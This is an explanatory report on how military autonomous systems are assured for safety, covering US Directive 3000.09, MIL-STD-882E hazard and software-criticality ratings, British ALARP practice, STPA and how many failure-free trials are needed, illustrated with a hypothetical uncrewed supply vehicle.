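For autonomous weapons, the main US standard is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and also semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Testing, training and doctrine together have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon meets three conditions:

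- It functions as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adaptive enemies who take realistic countermeasures.
- It completes an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator for further input.
- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

In these conditions, "failure" covers problems caused by jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a supplier cannot excuse an unintended engagement by blaming the enemy or the operator. To "minimise" failures means to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. The Department of Defense rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets, for the same reason that the supply vehicle needs delivery targets.

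None of the three conditions contains a number. "As anticipated" depends on what somebody anticipated and wrote down, and "acceptable levels" on what somebody agreed to accept. The directive's AI principles partly address this by requiring each AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. The directive also makes Pentagon officials responsible for turning such principles into concrete, testable requirements. A programme with a poor intended-use statement could still claim to meet the standard, and a reviewer would have little to check the claim against.

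The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, including the supply vehicle. If the army added a gun that chose its own targets, the directive's standard would apply, but mainly to the gun. An unintended engagement is a use of force against something that commanders or operators did not mean to target, which would not normally include running over a mechanic. For that kind of harm, the directive relies on MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard.

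The directive's wording may already be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, but on 23 September Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 text as current.

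By law, the Secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Part of the standard may also become law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase already in the directive.

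The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), guidance for everyone the authority regulates, sets out a more general rule that is easier to turn into numbers. Where AI could affect an aircraft's airworthiness, for instance in its flight controls, developers must define performance targets for the operating context and then show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

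The target and the required confidence are separate choices. Two functions might both have a target of one failure in 10,000 uses, but the army could accept 80% confidence for a cargo display and require 99% for the brakes. For many uncrewed aircraft, the authority also adjusts its scrutiny to the intended use and the danger the aircraft poses to other people. A drone restricted to an empty range can therefore face lighter scrutiny than the same drone over a town.

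### Matching what the system replaces

Deriving a performance target from scratch is difficult. The Military Aviation Authority offers an alternative when AI replaces or assists existing software or human decision-making. Developers have to consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent" to them.

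Requiring an uncrewed vehicle to be as safe as the crewed one it replaces is attractive because people already tolerate that level of risk. Suppose a crewed supply vehicle fails once in 100,000 encounters, and would fail ten times as often without its driver. The developer of the uncrewed version must find that tenfold improvement elsewhere, and cannot claim equivalence just because the detector is as good as before.

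An overall comparison can hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose crewed lorries on this route injure three people a year, two crew members and one soldier on foot. The uncrewed fleet has no crew to injure, but it injures two soldiers on foot a year. Total injuries fall by a third, while injuries to soldiers on foot double. A commander might reasonably accept that exchange, but the comparison should list injuries to crew and injuries to people on foot separately.

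Exposure can also change. If the army no longer needs drivers, it may run three times as many trips, and an equal injury rate per trip would then mean three times as many injuries. There may also be no good baseline, because an army probably knows how many people its lorries have hit but is unlikely to have counted how many they encountered. Equivalence therefore works best as a minimum requirement, alongside an absolute limit on yearly harm.

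### Approving a few tasks at a time

Under task-based certification, the army can approve a system for a few tasks first and add others as evidence grows, rather than approve the whole statement of intended use at once. It could start by approving the supply vehicle for daylight trips across a depot yard closed to people on foot. Some months later it might add the open road by day, then night driving, and finally the stretch that the vehicle shares with soldiers.

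The army would get useful work from the vehicle early, and the first failures would happen where they could do least harm. Mechanics and supervisors would learn how it behaves before anyone's life depended on it. Each approval would also rest on a smaller claim, which testers could examine more thoroughly.

Evidence from easy tasks may reveal little about performance on hard ones, though. Months of driving in an empty yard will show whether the brakes and radio link work, but will provide almost no evidence about whether the detector finds people. An examiner who sees a learner driver stop for one pedestrian can assume that the learner would also stop for someone on crutches, but it isn't safe to assume this of a detector. Before approving the vehicle for the shared road, the army could instead put a safety driver aboard there and record what the software would have done alone.

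Retesting is the largest burden of approving tasks one at a time. Suppose the army adds six tasks this way, and the developer retrains the detector for each. Because retraining can make the detector worse at earlier tasks, testers have to repeat the tests for those tasks each time. They would run 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 task tests, compared with six if the army approved all the tasks together. If the developer leaves the model unchanged and the army only widens the permission, the total is about six. The Military Aviation Authority recommends fixed models for early uses of machine learning in aircraft, and warns that systems that keep adapting in service would be much harder to certify.

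Switching between tasks creates hazards that testing each task separately would miss. If a vehicle's software is still in road mode at the unloading point, the vehicle may pull away with a loader behind it. For weapons, the Department of Defense can require extra tests of each new operating state after the first operational trials. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

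The method suits the supply vehicle because its tasks happen in different places. It is less useful for a weapon that must detect, classify and fire within seconds, although the approving authority can still limit the types of target. In 2003, for example, the US Army could have approved Patriot for use only against ballistic missiles, withholding its self-defence role against anti-radiation missiles. That would probably have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18C, which the software had labelled a ballistic missile. It would also have left the batteries without a defence they might have needed.

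### When the mission changes

Commanders change missions in war, and they will use a system more widely than its approval allows. A forward base might have four wounded soldiers, no ambulance and a supply vehicle about to drive back empty. Hardly anyone would refuse to carry the wounded just because the statement prohibits passengers. But carrying them changes what counts as safe behaviour, even though the software is unchanged. Braking that is harmless to crates could injure someone on a stretcher, and a rule to stop and wait for the supervisor could kill a soldier who needs surgery within the hour.

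Enemies will look for the limits too. Once they learn that the vehicle stops for anything shaped like a person, they can use a uniformed dummy to stop it in an ambush. A developer could make the vehicle less likely to stop, but that would endanger real people. No wording of the requirement removes the conflict between protecting people and resisting such tricks.

A week after the order to revise Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning that weakened safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian harm. He argued that adversaries could deliberately trigger such incidents in hastily fielded systems to make host countries restrict American bases or overflights.

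The usual first response is to set explicit limits. Under the directive, senior US commanders must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval. Developers can build some limits into the software, such as a map boundary that the vehicle will not cross. But a built-in boundary could trap a vehicle under attack if its only escape route crosses that boundary, and jamming can cause errors in the vehicle's estimate of where the boundary is. A commander might prefer a written limit because it is easier to break in an emergency, although this also makes it a weaker safeguard.

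Another reply is to approve the system again when its use changes. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. But a team could make ten small changes without any one of them seeming substantial. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

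Time is another difficulty. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing and review can take longer than a supplier needs to build the next version of a model, while units have good reason to want models retrained on fresh data from the front. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. This could make the wait much shorter, but it would not help in an emergency like that of the base with four casualties.

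Testers can also go beyond the intended conditions. The White House memorandum calls for military AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a sensible aim, but testing for it could go on indefinitely. The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test AI in all foreseeable operating conditions, let alone the unforeseeable ones. In a realistic programme, testers would ask soldiers what else they are likely to do with the vehicle, then test the three or four most likely uses, which would surely include carrying casualties.

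These replies work fairly well for changes that somebody foresees weeks ahead, but poorly for sudden ones, when the commander has to take an untested risk. The statement is still useful then if it gives the reason for each limit. For example, "No passengers, because the empty vehicle can brake at 4 metres per second squared and has no restraints" is more useful to the commander than "No passengers" alone, since it suggests strapping down the stretchers and driving slowly.

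### Who sets the use

The supplier and the military may disagree about what a system is for, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon did publicly in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon had asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Pentagon officials feared that the company would try to restrict operations it disapproved of. In February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain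 risk. Anthropic challenged these orders in two courts. A district court granted it a preliminary injunction in March, but an appeals court denied its request for a stay in April.

The military has the better claim to define the mission because it knows the enemy and answers for the result. A supplier that could switch off a system during an operation would also be a hazard. The White House memorandum now requires contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can disable a fielded AI system, or materially modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modifications also helps testers, because their results apply only to the version they tested. But "lawful" is not a standard of reliability, since the law permits many uses for which nobody has any evidence, and the supplier may know more than anyone else about where its model fails. Amodei's claim was about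 reliability, so tests against a stated use could in principle settle it. As of April 2026, however, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Suppliers could reasonably be required to disclose the limits they know of. The military would then write the intended use and have a named officer sign for any use that goes beyond the evidence.

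## Finding the hazards and deciding how much scrutiny each function needs

Once the army has written down what its supply vehicle is for, a safety team can work out how the vehicle might hurt someone. The team cannot examine every function equally closely, so it also has to decide which ones need the most scrutiny. American programmes follow MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard, which has one procedure for rating hazards in general and another for deciding how thoroughly to examine software.

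### Listing the hazards

The standard requires a systematic search for hazards that covers hardware, software, the way people interact with both, and the intended use. It must also cover the system's whole life, including testing, maintenance and disposal. A first list for the supply vehicle might include a detector that misses a person on the road, brakes that fail on a slope, wheels that turn while a mechanic has an arm in the wheel arch, and a battery that catches fire while charging beside a tanker.

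Each hazard goes into a tracking system that the contractor and the government can read. The entry for the first one might describe the detector failing to recognise a person lying down, so that the vehicle does not brake and runs them over. Possible causes would include too few training images of people lying down, a dirty lens and a low sun. The entry also records the initial risk, the target risk, the protective measures the team has chosen, and the evidence that they work.

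### Rating severity and probability

The team next gives each hazard a severity category, which depends on what the mishap could do.

| Severity | Harm to people | Loss of money or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
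| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

Either column is enough to place a hazard in a category. The standard also has a scale for environmental damage. Running over a soldier is Catastrophic because it could kill him. Scraping a parked lorry would usually be Negligible, but rupturing a fuel tanker could be Catastrophic under either column.

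The team then picks a probability level. The standard describes each level in words, for a single item and for a whole fleet. Probability and severity together determine the risk.

| Probability | In one item's life | Across the fleet | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Often | Continuously | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | Several times | Frequently | High | High | Serious | Medium |
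| Occasional | Likely at some time | Several times | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | So unlikely that it may never happen | Unlikely but possible | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards the designers have removed altogether. Warnings, training and protective equipment can make a mishap less likely, but under the standard they cannot justify this level.

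Brakes are a good first case because lorry brakes have a long service record. Suppose the records suggest that brake failures in the fleet of 20 vehicles would kill about three people in ten years. For the fleet, three deaths count as "several times", so the probability is Occasional and the risk is High. But a single vehicle has only about a one-in-seven chance of killing someone this way, which sounds more like "unlikely but possible", so the probability for one vehicle is Remote and the risk is Serious.

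A careless team could get an even lower rating by calculating the probability per kilometre. The standard defines Improbable as generally less than one in a million, without specifying a unit such as kilometres or years. If the fleet drives 15 million kilometres in those ten years, it has one fatal brake failure every 5 million kilometres, so the probability per kilometre would be Improbable and the risk Medium. To limit this confusion, the standard requires each programme to document the numerical definitions it uses. The fleet figure is the relevant one for soldiers on the road, since any of the 20 vehicles could hit them.

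### Why software gets no probability rating

Engineers can estimate how often brake hoses fail from wear by counting how many have burst. Software faults are present from the first day rather than caused by wear, and they do harm only in certain situations. According to the standard, software is usually written for one application, so historical data cannot supply its probability of failure. The standard therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over the hardware.

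Testers can measure how often a learned detector misses people, but that rate applies only to a particular mix of scenes. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 on an ordinary day, but one in 100 of those lying down. If shelling makes one person in ten lie down, the detector will miss at least one person in 1,000, which is at least ten times the ordinary rate, even though the software hasn't changed. The measured rate is still useful evidence, but the army would have to know how often each kind of scene occurs before treating that rate as the probability of a mishap.

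### From control to a level of rigour

The standard has five software control categories. A function's category depends on how much authority the function has and what else could prevent the mishap. The examples from the supply vehicle are simplified.

| Control category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way to detect an error and intervene safely | The detector alone decides when to brake |
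| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | The detector controls braking, with a separate stop device behind it |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each defined hazardous condition | The vehicle moves only while the detector and several independent sensors all find the path clear |
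| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A planning screen shows which roads are usually busy |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | A list of the crates on board |

The second and third categories also cover some software that only displays information. Such software falls into category 2 if the operator must act immediately on what it shows and has enough time to do so. The supply vehicle's supervisor would not have enough time to respond when emergency braking is needed, because the video may arrive two seconds late.

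The control category and the severity of the hazard together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

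The index sets the level of rigour. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the function cannot affect safety.

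If a programme skips any required work, the standard treats the gap itself as a risk, rated High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager can then pay for the missing work or ask the appropriate authority to accept the risk formally.

### The detector's rating

The detector is in category 1 because it alone controls braking. A miss could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic and the index is 1.

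Suppose the army now adds an independent stop device, a range sensor that cuts the drive when anything comes too close. This may prevent many deaths, but it only moves the detector to category 2, where the index for a Catastrophic hazard is still 1, so the detector needs as much analysis as before.

To reach index 2, the design has to qualify for category 3. One range sensor is unlikely to be enough, because it might miss someone lying flat or fail in the same dust that obscures the camera's view. The designers could instead keep the brakes on by default and release them only while the detector and at least two other sensors that fail in different ways all indicate that the path is clear. The detector alone could then no longer set the vehicle moving. The team would still have to show that the protection works for each hazardous condition on its list, including dust, darkness and people lying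 down.

The other way to reduce the scrutiny the detector needs is to make the mishap less severe. If the worst possible injury were the loss of a foot, the severity would be Critical, and the same detector would have an index of 2 in category 2, or 3 in category 3. But a loaded lorry can crush someone at walking pace, so a lower speed limit alone would not justify a lower severity.

The detector now needs less work, but the team still has to rate any software in the stop device, because that software also protects against a fatal mishap. However, a simple, hand-written rule for a range sensor is much easier to analyse than the detector.

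### What the standard lacks for learned software

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), of the US Navy's warfare centres, concluded in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that a team probably cannot complete all the work for index 1 on a learned function, because of the code analysis it requires. For the most critical software, that analysis includes testing to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. In a hand-written braking rule, the conditions might be "object in path" and "closer than 15 metres". A neural network's code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and it runs in much the same way whether the camera is pointing at a soldier or a bush, so a team could run every line in testing and learn almost nothing about which people the network fails to detect.

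Testing every possible input would not work either. A small greyscale image might have 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades. The number of different images that size has more than 24,000 digits.

Nagy and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for category 3 wherever a learned function could cause a Catastrophic mishap. This is good advice, but it only partly solves the problem because index 2 still requires design analysis. Their list of questions includes what it means to analyse the design of a network that even its developer does not fully understand.

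The larger gap is in the data, because none of the tasks the standard attaches to each index requires anyone to examine the examples the software learned from. A programme could complete every task without noticing that hardly any of those examples show a person lying down. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), by a Navy engineer, quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft revision, which called the standard's guidance on AI "woefully lacking" because software safety analysis had for years assumed deterministic software. Such software always gives the same output for the same input. That assumption is perhaps not the main difficulty with the supply vehicle, since a fixed detector can be deterministic and still miss the same soldier every time.

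### Extra tasks for data, training and model choice

To find out what such analysis should involve, the Navy team invented a delivery system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. Handing a package to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap. The existing method for rating severity and control worked as well for learned functions as for ordinary ones. The team needed new questions only when deciding how to examine a function it had already rated.

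The first question is whether the function counts as learned for safety purposes. Nagy and colleagues give a function one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated images, and one point if they built it from a sample of the situations in which it will operate. Any function that scores above zero needs extra analysis. The supply vehicle's detector would score at least one, because no set of photographs can include every soldier on every road.

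The developer then has to justify using a learned function. An ordinary range sensor and a hand-written rule could stop the supply vehicle for any solid object. A learned detector is needed only if the vehicle must tell a person from a bush, for example to avoid stopping every few metres on an overgrown track. If learning is needed, the developer has to consider whether there is enough data for a deep neural network or whether an older, simpler method would do. The developer also has to explain why a human or conventional software cannot check the output.

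The remaining questions are about data. Where did the training examples come from, and do they match what the system will receive in service? Will an outside organisation review them? Could a corrupted input, such as a camera frame with half its pixels missing, cause an error that the training did not cover? If so, the team must decide whether it can find or create enough realistic examples of that corruption.

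*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) includes these questions in an AI development plan that the government can require in a contract. This is practical because a contractor who has already built the detector has little reason to reconsider whether it should exist. Green describes the wider Navy scheme as fourteen level-of-rigour tasks across requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The number of tasks that apply depends on how much confidence the function needs.

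Army engineers have reached similar conclusions. Schumeg's *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (2022) called for new rigour tasks, a defined level of autonomy and a criticality index for AI. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes work at the Army Aviation and Missile Command's safety office to adapt nearly the whole process, from the severity criteria to the handling of defect reports. Her concerns include pruning, in which developers remove parts of a trained network so that it runs on a smaller computer. Pruning might leave the overall score almost unchanged while damaging performance on rare cases, such as people lying down.

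These proposals all make sense given how learned software fails. But the Navy team developed its tasks on an invented system, and nobody has published a comparison showing that programmes using the tasks have fewer mishaps. The Army also still needs better methods. In a presentation from its Armaments Center, Werner (2025) listed new ways to test whether AI is safe and reliable among the centre's requirements.

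### No new edition yet

The Pentagon began a formal review of the standard in February 2021. US law favours standards written outside government where these are practical, so the reviewers first looked for a replacement. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that they considered 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. They rejected it in December 2022, partly because it did not require approval before a programme exposed people to a hazard.

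An amendment, Change 1, followed on 27 September 2023. It added mitigating civilian harm to the standard's aims and made minor corrections, but it did not add rigour tasks for AI. At an NDIA conference in October 2024, Pentagon officials reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The officials had not yet decided whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt something else. If they chose to revise it, the Air Force would publish the next edition, MIL-STD-882F, in stages.

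No such edition appears to have come out by December 2026. A commercial catalogue lists the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which includes Change 1, as the current version. In January 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Pentagon's web page on AI assurance still read "coming soon".

Meanwhile, individual organisations are adding their own guidance. In May, the Air Force (2026) issued extra system and software safety instructions for one of its test centres. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance (2025)* proposes taking some of the missing detail from the car industry's safety standard. MIL-STD-882E does not require contractors to provide AI-specific analysis, so a programme manager who wants it today should write it into the contract.

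### Hazards with nothing broken

One traditional way to find hazards is to consider what would happen if each part of a machine failed. For the supply vehicle, the camera might go dark, the radio link might drop or a brake hose might burst. This work is necessary, but people can also get hurt when every part works as designed.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, looks for these cases by examining commands. Its central idea is the unsafe control action, a command that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. The controller that gives the command can be a person or a piece of software. Mutuel describes four steps:

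1. The team decides which losses matter, and to whom. For the supply vehicle, it would consult soldiers, loaders, mechanics and supervisors, and would also consider civilians on the road.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. The supervisor sends the vehicle permission to proceed, for example, and the driving software commands the brakes.
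3. It goes through each command and finds the situations in which that command would be unsafe.
4. It works out how each unsafe command could come about, and why a correct command might not take effect. The causes can include training, doctrine and misunderstandings as well as faults.

In the third step, a command can be unsafe in four ways. Braking gives an example of each:

| What goes wrong with the command | Example |
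|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | The vehicle does not brake for a soldier in its path |
| It comes when it should not | The vehicle brakes sharply with a crewed lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The vehicle brakes when it is already too close to stop |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The vehicle releases its brakes while someone is still in front of it |

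The last of these can happen even when nothing is broken. Suppose a soldier steps in front of the vehicle, which stops correctly 2 metres away. He kneels to pick up a dropped crate and is then below the camera's view. After ten seconds without detecting anyone, the software asks the supervisor for permission to proceed. Her screen shows the same camera view of an empty road. She assumes the vehicle would not have asked if somebody were there, so she agrees. The software treats her answer as confirmation that the path is clear, and the vehicle drives over the soldier.

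The camera, detector, radio, brakes and supervisor all did what the designers expected. The mistake is that the software and the supervisor each rely on the other to check the ground in front of the bumper, which neither can see. A list of parts failures would miss this because every case on it involves something that has stopped working. The usual remedy in those cases is to stop the vehicle, but here it had already stopped.

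The analysis leads to the requirement that, once the vehicle has detected someone within 3 metres, it must not move until it has detected them leaving or another sensor has checked the blind spot. Testers can assess this by having a dummy drop out of the camera's view and then giving the vehicle permission to proceed.

A team using MIL-STD-882E can also find such a hazard, because the standard's definition of a hazard does not require anything to fail and its search includes how people interact with the system. STPA makes a team more likely to look. Mutuel reports that when her office applied it to a family of future Army aircraft, it revealed missing interfaces and produced tests that spanned several specialties. Her slides do not compare it with other methods, and she describes it as "not a complete solution". The results also depend heavily on who takes part, since a team without a loader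 might never learn that people kneel in front of the bumper.

STPA also cannot predict what a learned detector will get wrong. An analyst can use it to establish that failing to brake for a person is unsafe, but needs data and trials to discover that the detector has trouble recognising people in wet ponchos.

### The British approach

British military aviation rules focus on risk to life, meaning the chance that an activity will kill someone. Those at risk include the system's operators, people who work near it and members of the public. The risk must be both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British defence applies the same two tests to other equipment.

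A tolerable risk is one below an upper limit. For ordinary workplaces, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested a limit of one death a year for every 1,000 workers exposed to a risk, and one for every 10,000 members of the public. Armies accept higher risks in combat, but it still matters who is exposed. Suppose the supply fleet kills one person every ten years, and 500 people regularly use the road. Each of them has a one-in-5,000 chance of being killed each year. That risk would be within the limit for workers if all 500 were soldiers, but twice the public limit if they were villagers. The American matrix would give both cases the same rating, because the severity and probability are the same.

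ALARP requires an organisation to keep reducing even a tolerable risk, unless the cost of a further safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose fitting a stop device to all 20 vehicles costs £200,000 and would prevent, on average, half a death over the fleet's life. If the army values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million and the army should fit the device. A £5 million system that prevented a further twentieth of a death would bring only £100,000 of benefit, and the army could reasonably decline it. MIL-STD-882E similarly calls for the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, but the British test puts more of the burden of justification on whoever wants to leave a measure out.

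The same reasoning determines how much scrutiny a function needs, so the Military Aviation Authority can ask for less evidence when a drone stays over an empty range. Its guidance on AI has no table that turns two ratings into a list of tasks. This suits learned software, because developers can choose whatever evidence is relevant without attempting a code analysis that would reveal little. However, two competent assessors may demand very different amounts of evidence, and a contractor can dispute both demands, whereas the American index gives the government a minimum to enforce.

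The British approach still depends on estimates of probability, because nobody can calculate the benefit of the stop device without some idea of how often the detector fails.

### How far to trust the ratings

Safety ratings can make a guess look like a measurement. Green reproduces lessons that the researcher Roel Dobbe drew from Leveson's work, including that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety. The brake example gives this concern some support, because the same estimate of three deaths was rated High, Serious or Medium depending on what the team counted.

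The categories are also very wide. In the standard's example figures, Remote covers probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a million, so two hazards can share a rating even when one is hundreds of times more likely than the other. Catastrophic covers both a single death and a tanker fire that kills 40 people.

The software index avoids part of this problem because it does not estimate probability, and the standard says the software table "is not an assessment of risk". The index's weak point is the control category, which can depend on a single judgement. A camera and a laser sensor have separate electronics, so a contractor may call them independent, but thick dust can blind both. If the army accepts the contractor's view, a function may move from category 2 to category 3 and no longer need code analysis. Someone who does not benefit from skipping that analysis should judge whether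 the sensors are independent.

Despite these faults, the ratings are useful for dividing up work. Braking clearly deserves more attention than the list of crates, even if nobody can give a precise probability of failure for either. Without an agreed table, the amount of analysis would probably depend on the remaining budget. The rule that unfinished analysis counts as a risk is especially valuable for learned software, because it stops a programme from assuming that functions it has not fully analysed are safe.

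The ratings are much weaker as evidence that a system is safe. A team that completes every task for index 1 has examined its software thoroughly but still does not know how many people the vehicle will hit. Writing the estimate beside each rating in plain terms, with its range and source, would help. "About three deaths in ten years across 20 vehicles, possibly as few as one or as many as eight, based on lorry brake records" is far more useful to a commander than "Catastrophic, Occasional". For the detector, the team might have to write that nobody yet knows how often it misses people lying down, because testers have not run enough trials.

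## How many trials it takes to show that a failure is rare

One supply vehicle meets about 1,500 people in a month. If it failed once in 10,000 encounters, ten times more often than the requirement allows, it would still get through about 86 months out of 100 without a failure. A run without failures is good evidence only if it is long enough that a vehicle that misses the requirement would probably have failed during it.

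### The formula

Call the failure rate that the army wants to rule out p. A vehicle that fails at that rate gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p, and through n encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a small number a, the chance they will accept of passing such a vehicle through luck. They then need enough encounters to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to a:

n ≥ ln(a) ÷ ln(1 − p)

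For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(a) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the number of clean encounters needed is about 3 divided by p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300 days |

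A small number of trials without a failure is weak evidence that failures are rare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that 20 failure-free trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and 50 with a rate as high as 5.8%.

Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra trials than setting a stricter target. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, testers need 16,094 trials without a failure for 80% confidence and 46,050 for 99%, less than three times as many. A target ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials at any confidence level.

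The 95% means that if the true failure rate were worse than the limit, a run this clean would happen at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. This is different from a 95% chance that the vehicle meets its requirement, which also depends on how good the vehicle was likely to be before testing.

The army wants this evidence before the vehicle shares a road with soldiers, so it would have to run all 20 vehicles for 300 days with a safety driver in each, or stage the encounters with dummies. Safety drivers complicate the count, because a driver who brakes early prevents anyone from seeing what the vehicle would have done. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe the usual solution, which is to reconstruct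 the missing outcome from data logged before the driver intervened. They caution that the reconstruction depends on a model and may be inconclusive.

### What one failure costs

If the vehicle fails once, the test must be long enough that a vehicle that fails too often would probably have failed at least twice. The number of encounters needed rises from about 3/p to about 4.74/p. For the supply vehicle, that means 474,000 encounters instead of 300,000, which adds 174 days. If it fails twice, the number rises to 630,000.

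These figures assume that testers chose the rule in advance. If they plan for a run without failures and extend the trial only if a failure occurs, the vehicle gets two chances to pass. A vehicle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a paper on testing AI agents, that any rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calibration. Statisticians can design tests that allow for early looks at the data. *Physical AI* describes one that compared robot control programs with up to 32% fewer trials and no loss of accuracy.

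Requiring zero failures also rejects good vehicles. A vehicle that failed half as often as the requirement allows would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 encounters. One that failed a tenth as often as allowed would have a 26% chance of failing the trial, or 8% if the army had planned from the start for 474,000 encounters with one failure allowed. A developer who wants to pass should therefore build a vehicle that fails about a tenth as often as the requirement allows.

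### Trials have to resemble real use

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the encounters the vehicle will have in service. Test teams often break this assumption unintentionally. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), they often already have a set of test cases whose mix does not match real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

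Even a representative trial contains few rare cases. If one encounter in 2,000 involves someone lying down, a trial of 300,000 includes 150 of them, and 150 encounters without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about one in 50. A detector that missed one in every 100 people lying down would have a 22% chance of detecting all 150. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 for this group have to stage about 3,000 encounters with dummies on the ground and count them separately.

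An enemy makes the problem much worse because he does not choose encounters at random. Suppose the vehicle meets its target of one failure in 100,000, and an enemy then finds a painted pattern that makes the detector miss one person in ten. If he gets the pattern into one encounter in 1,000, the overall failure rate rises elevenfold. The earlier trial was sound, but none of its encounters included the pattern.

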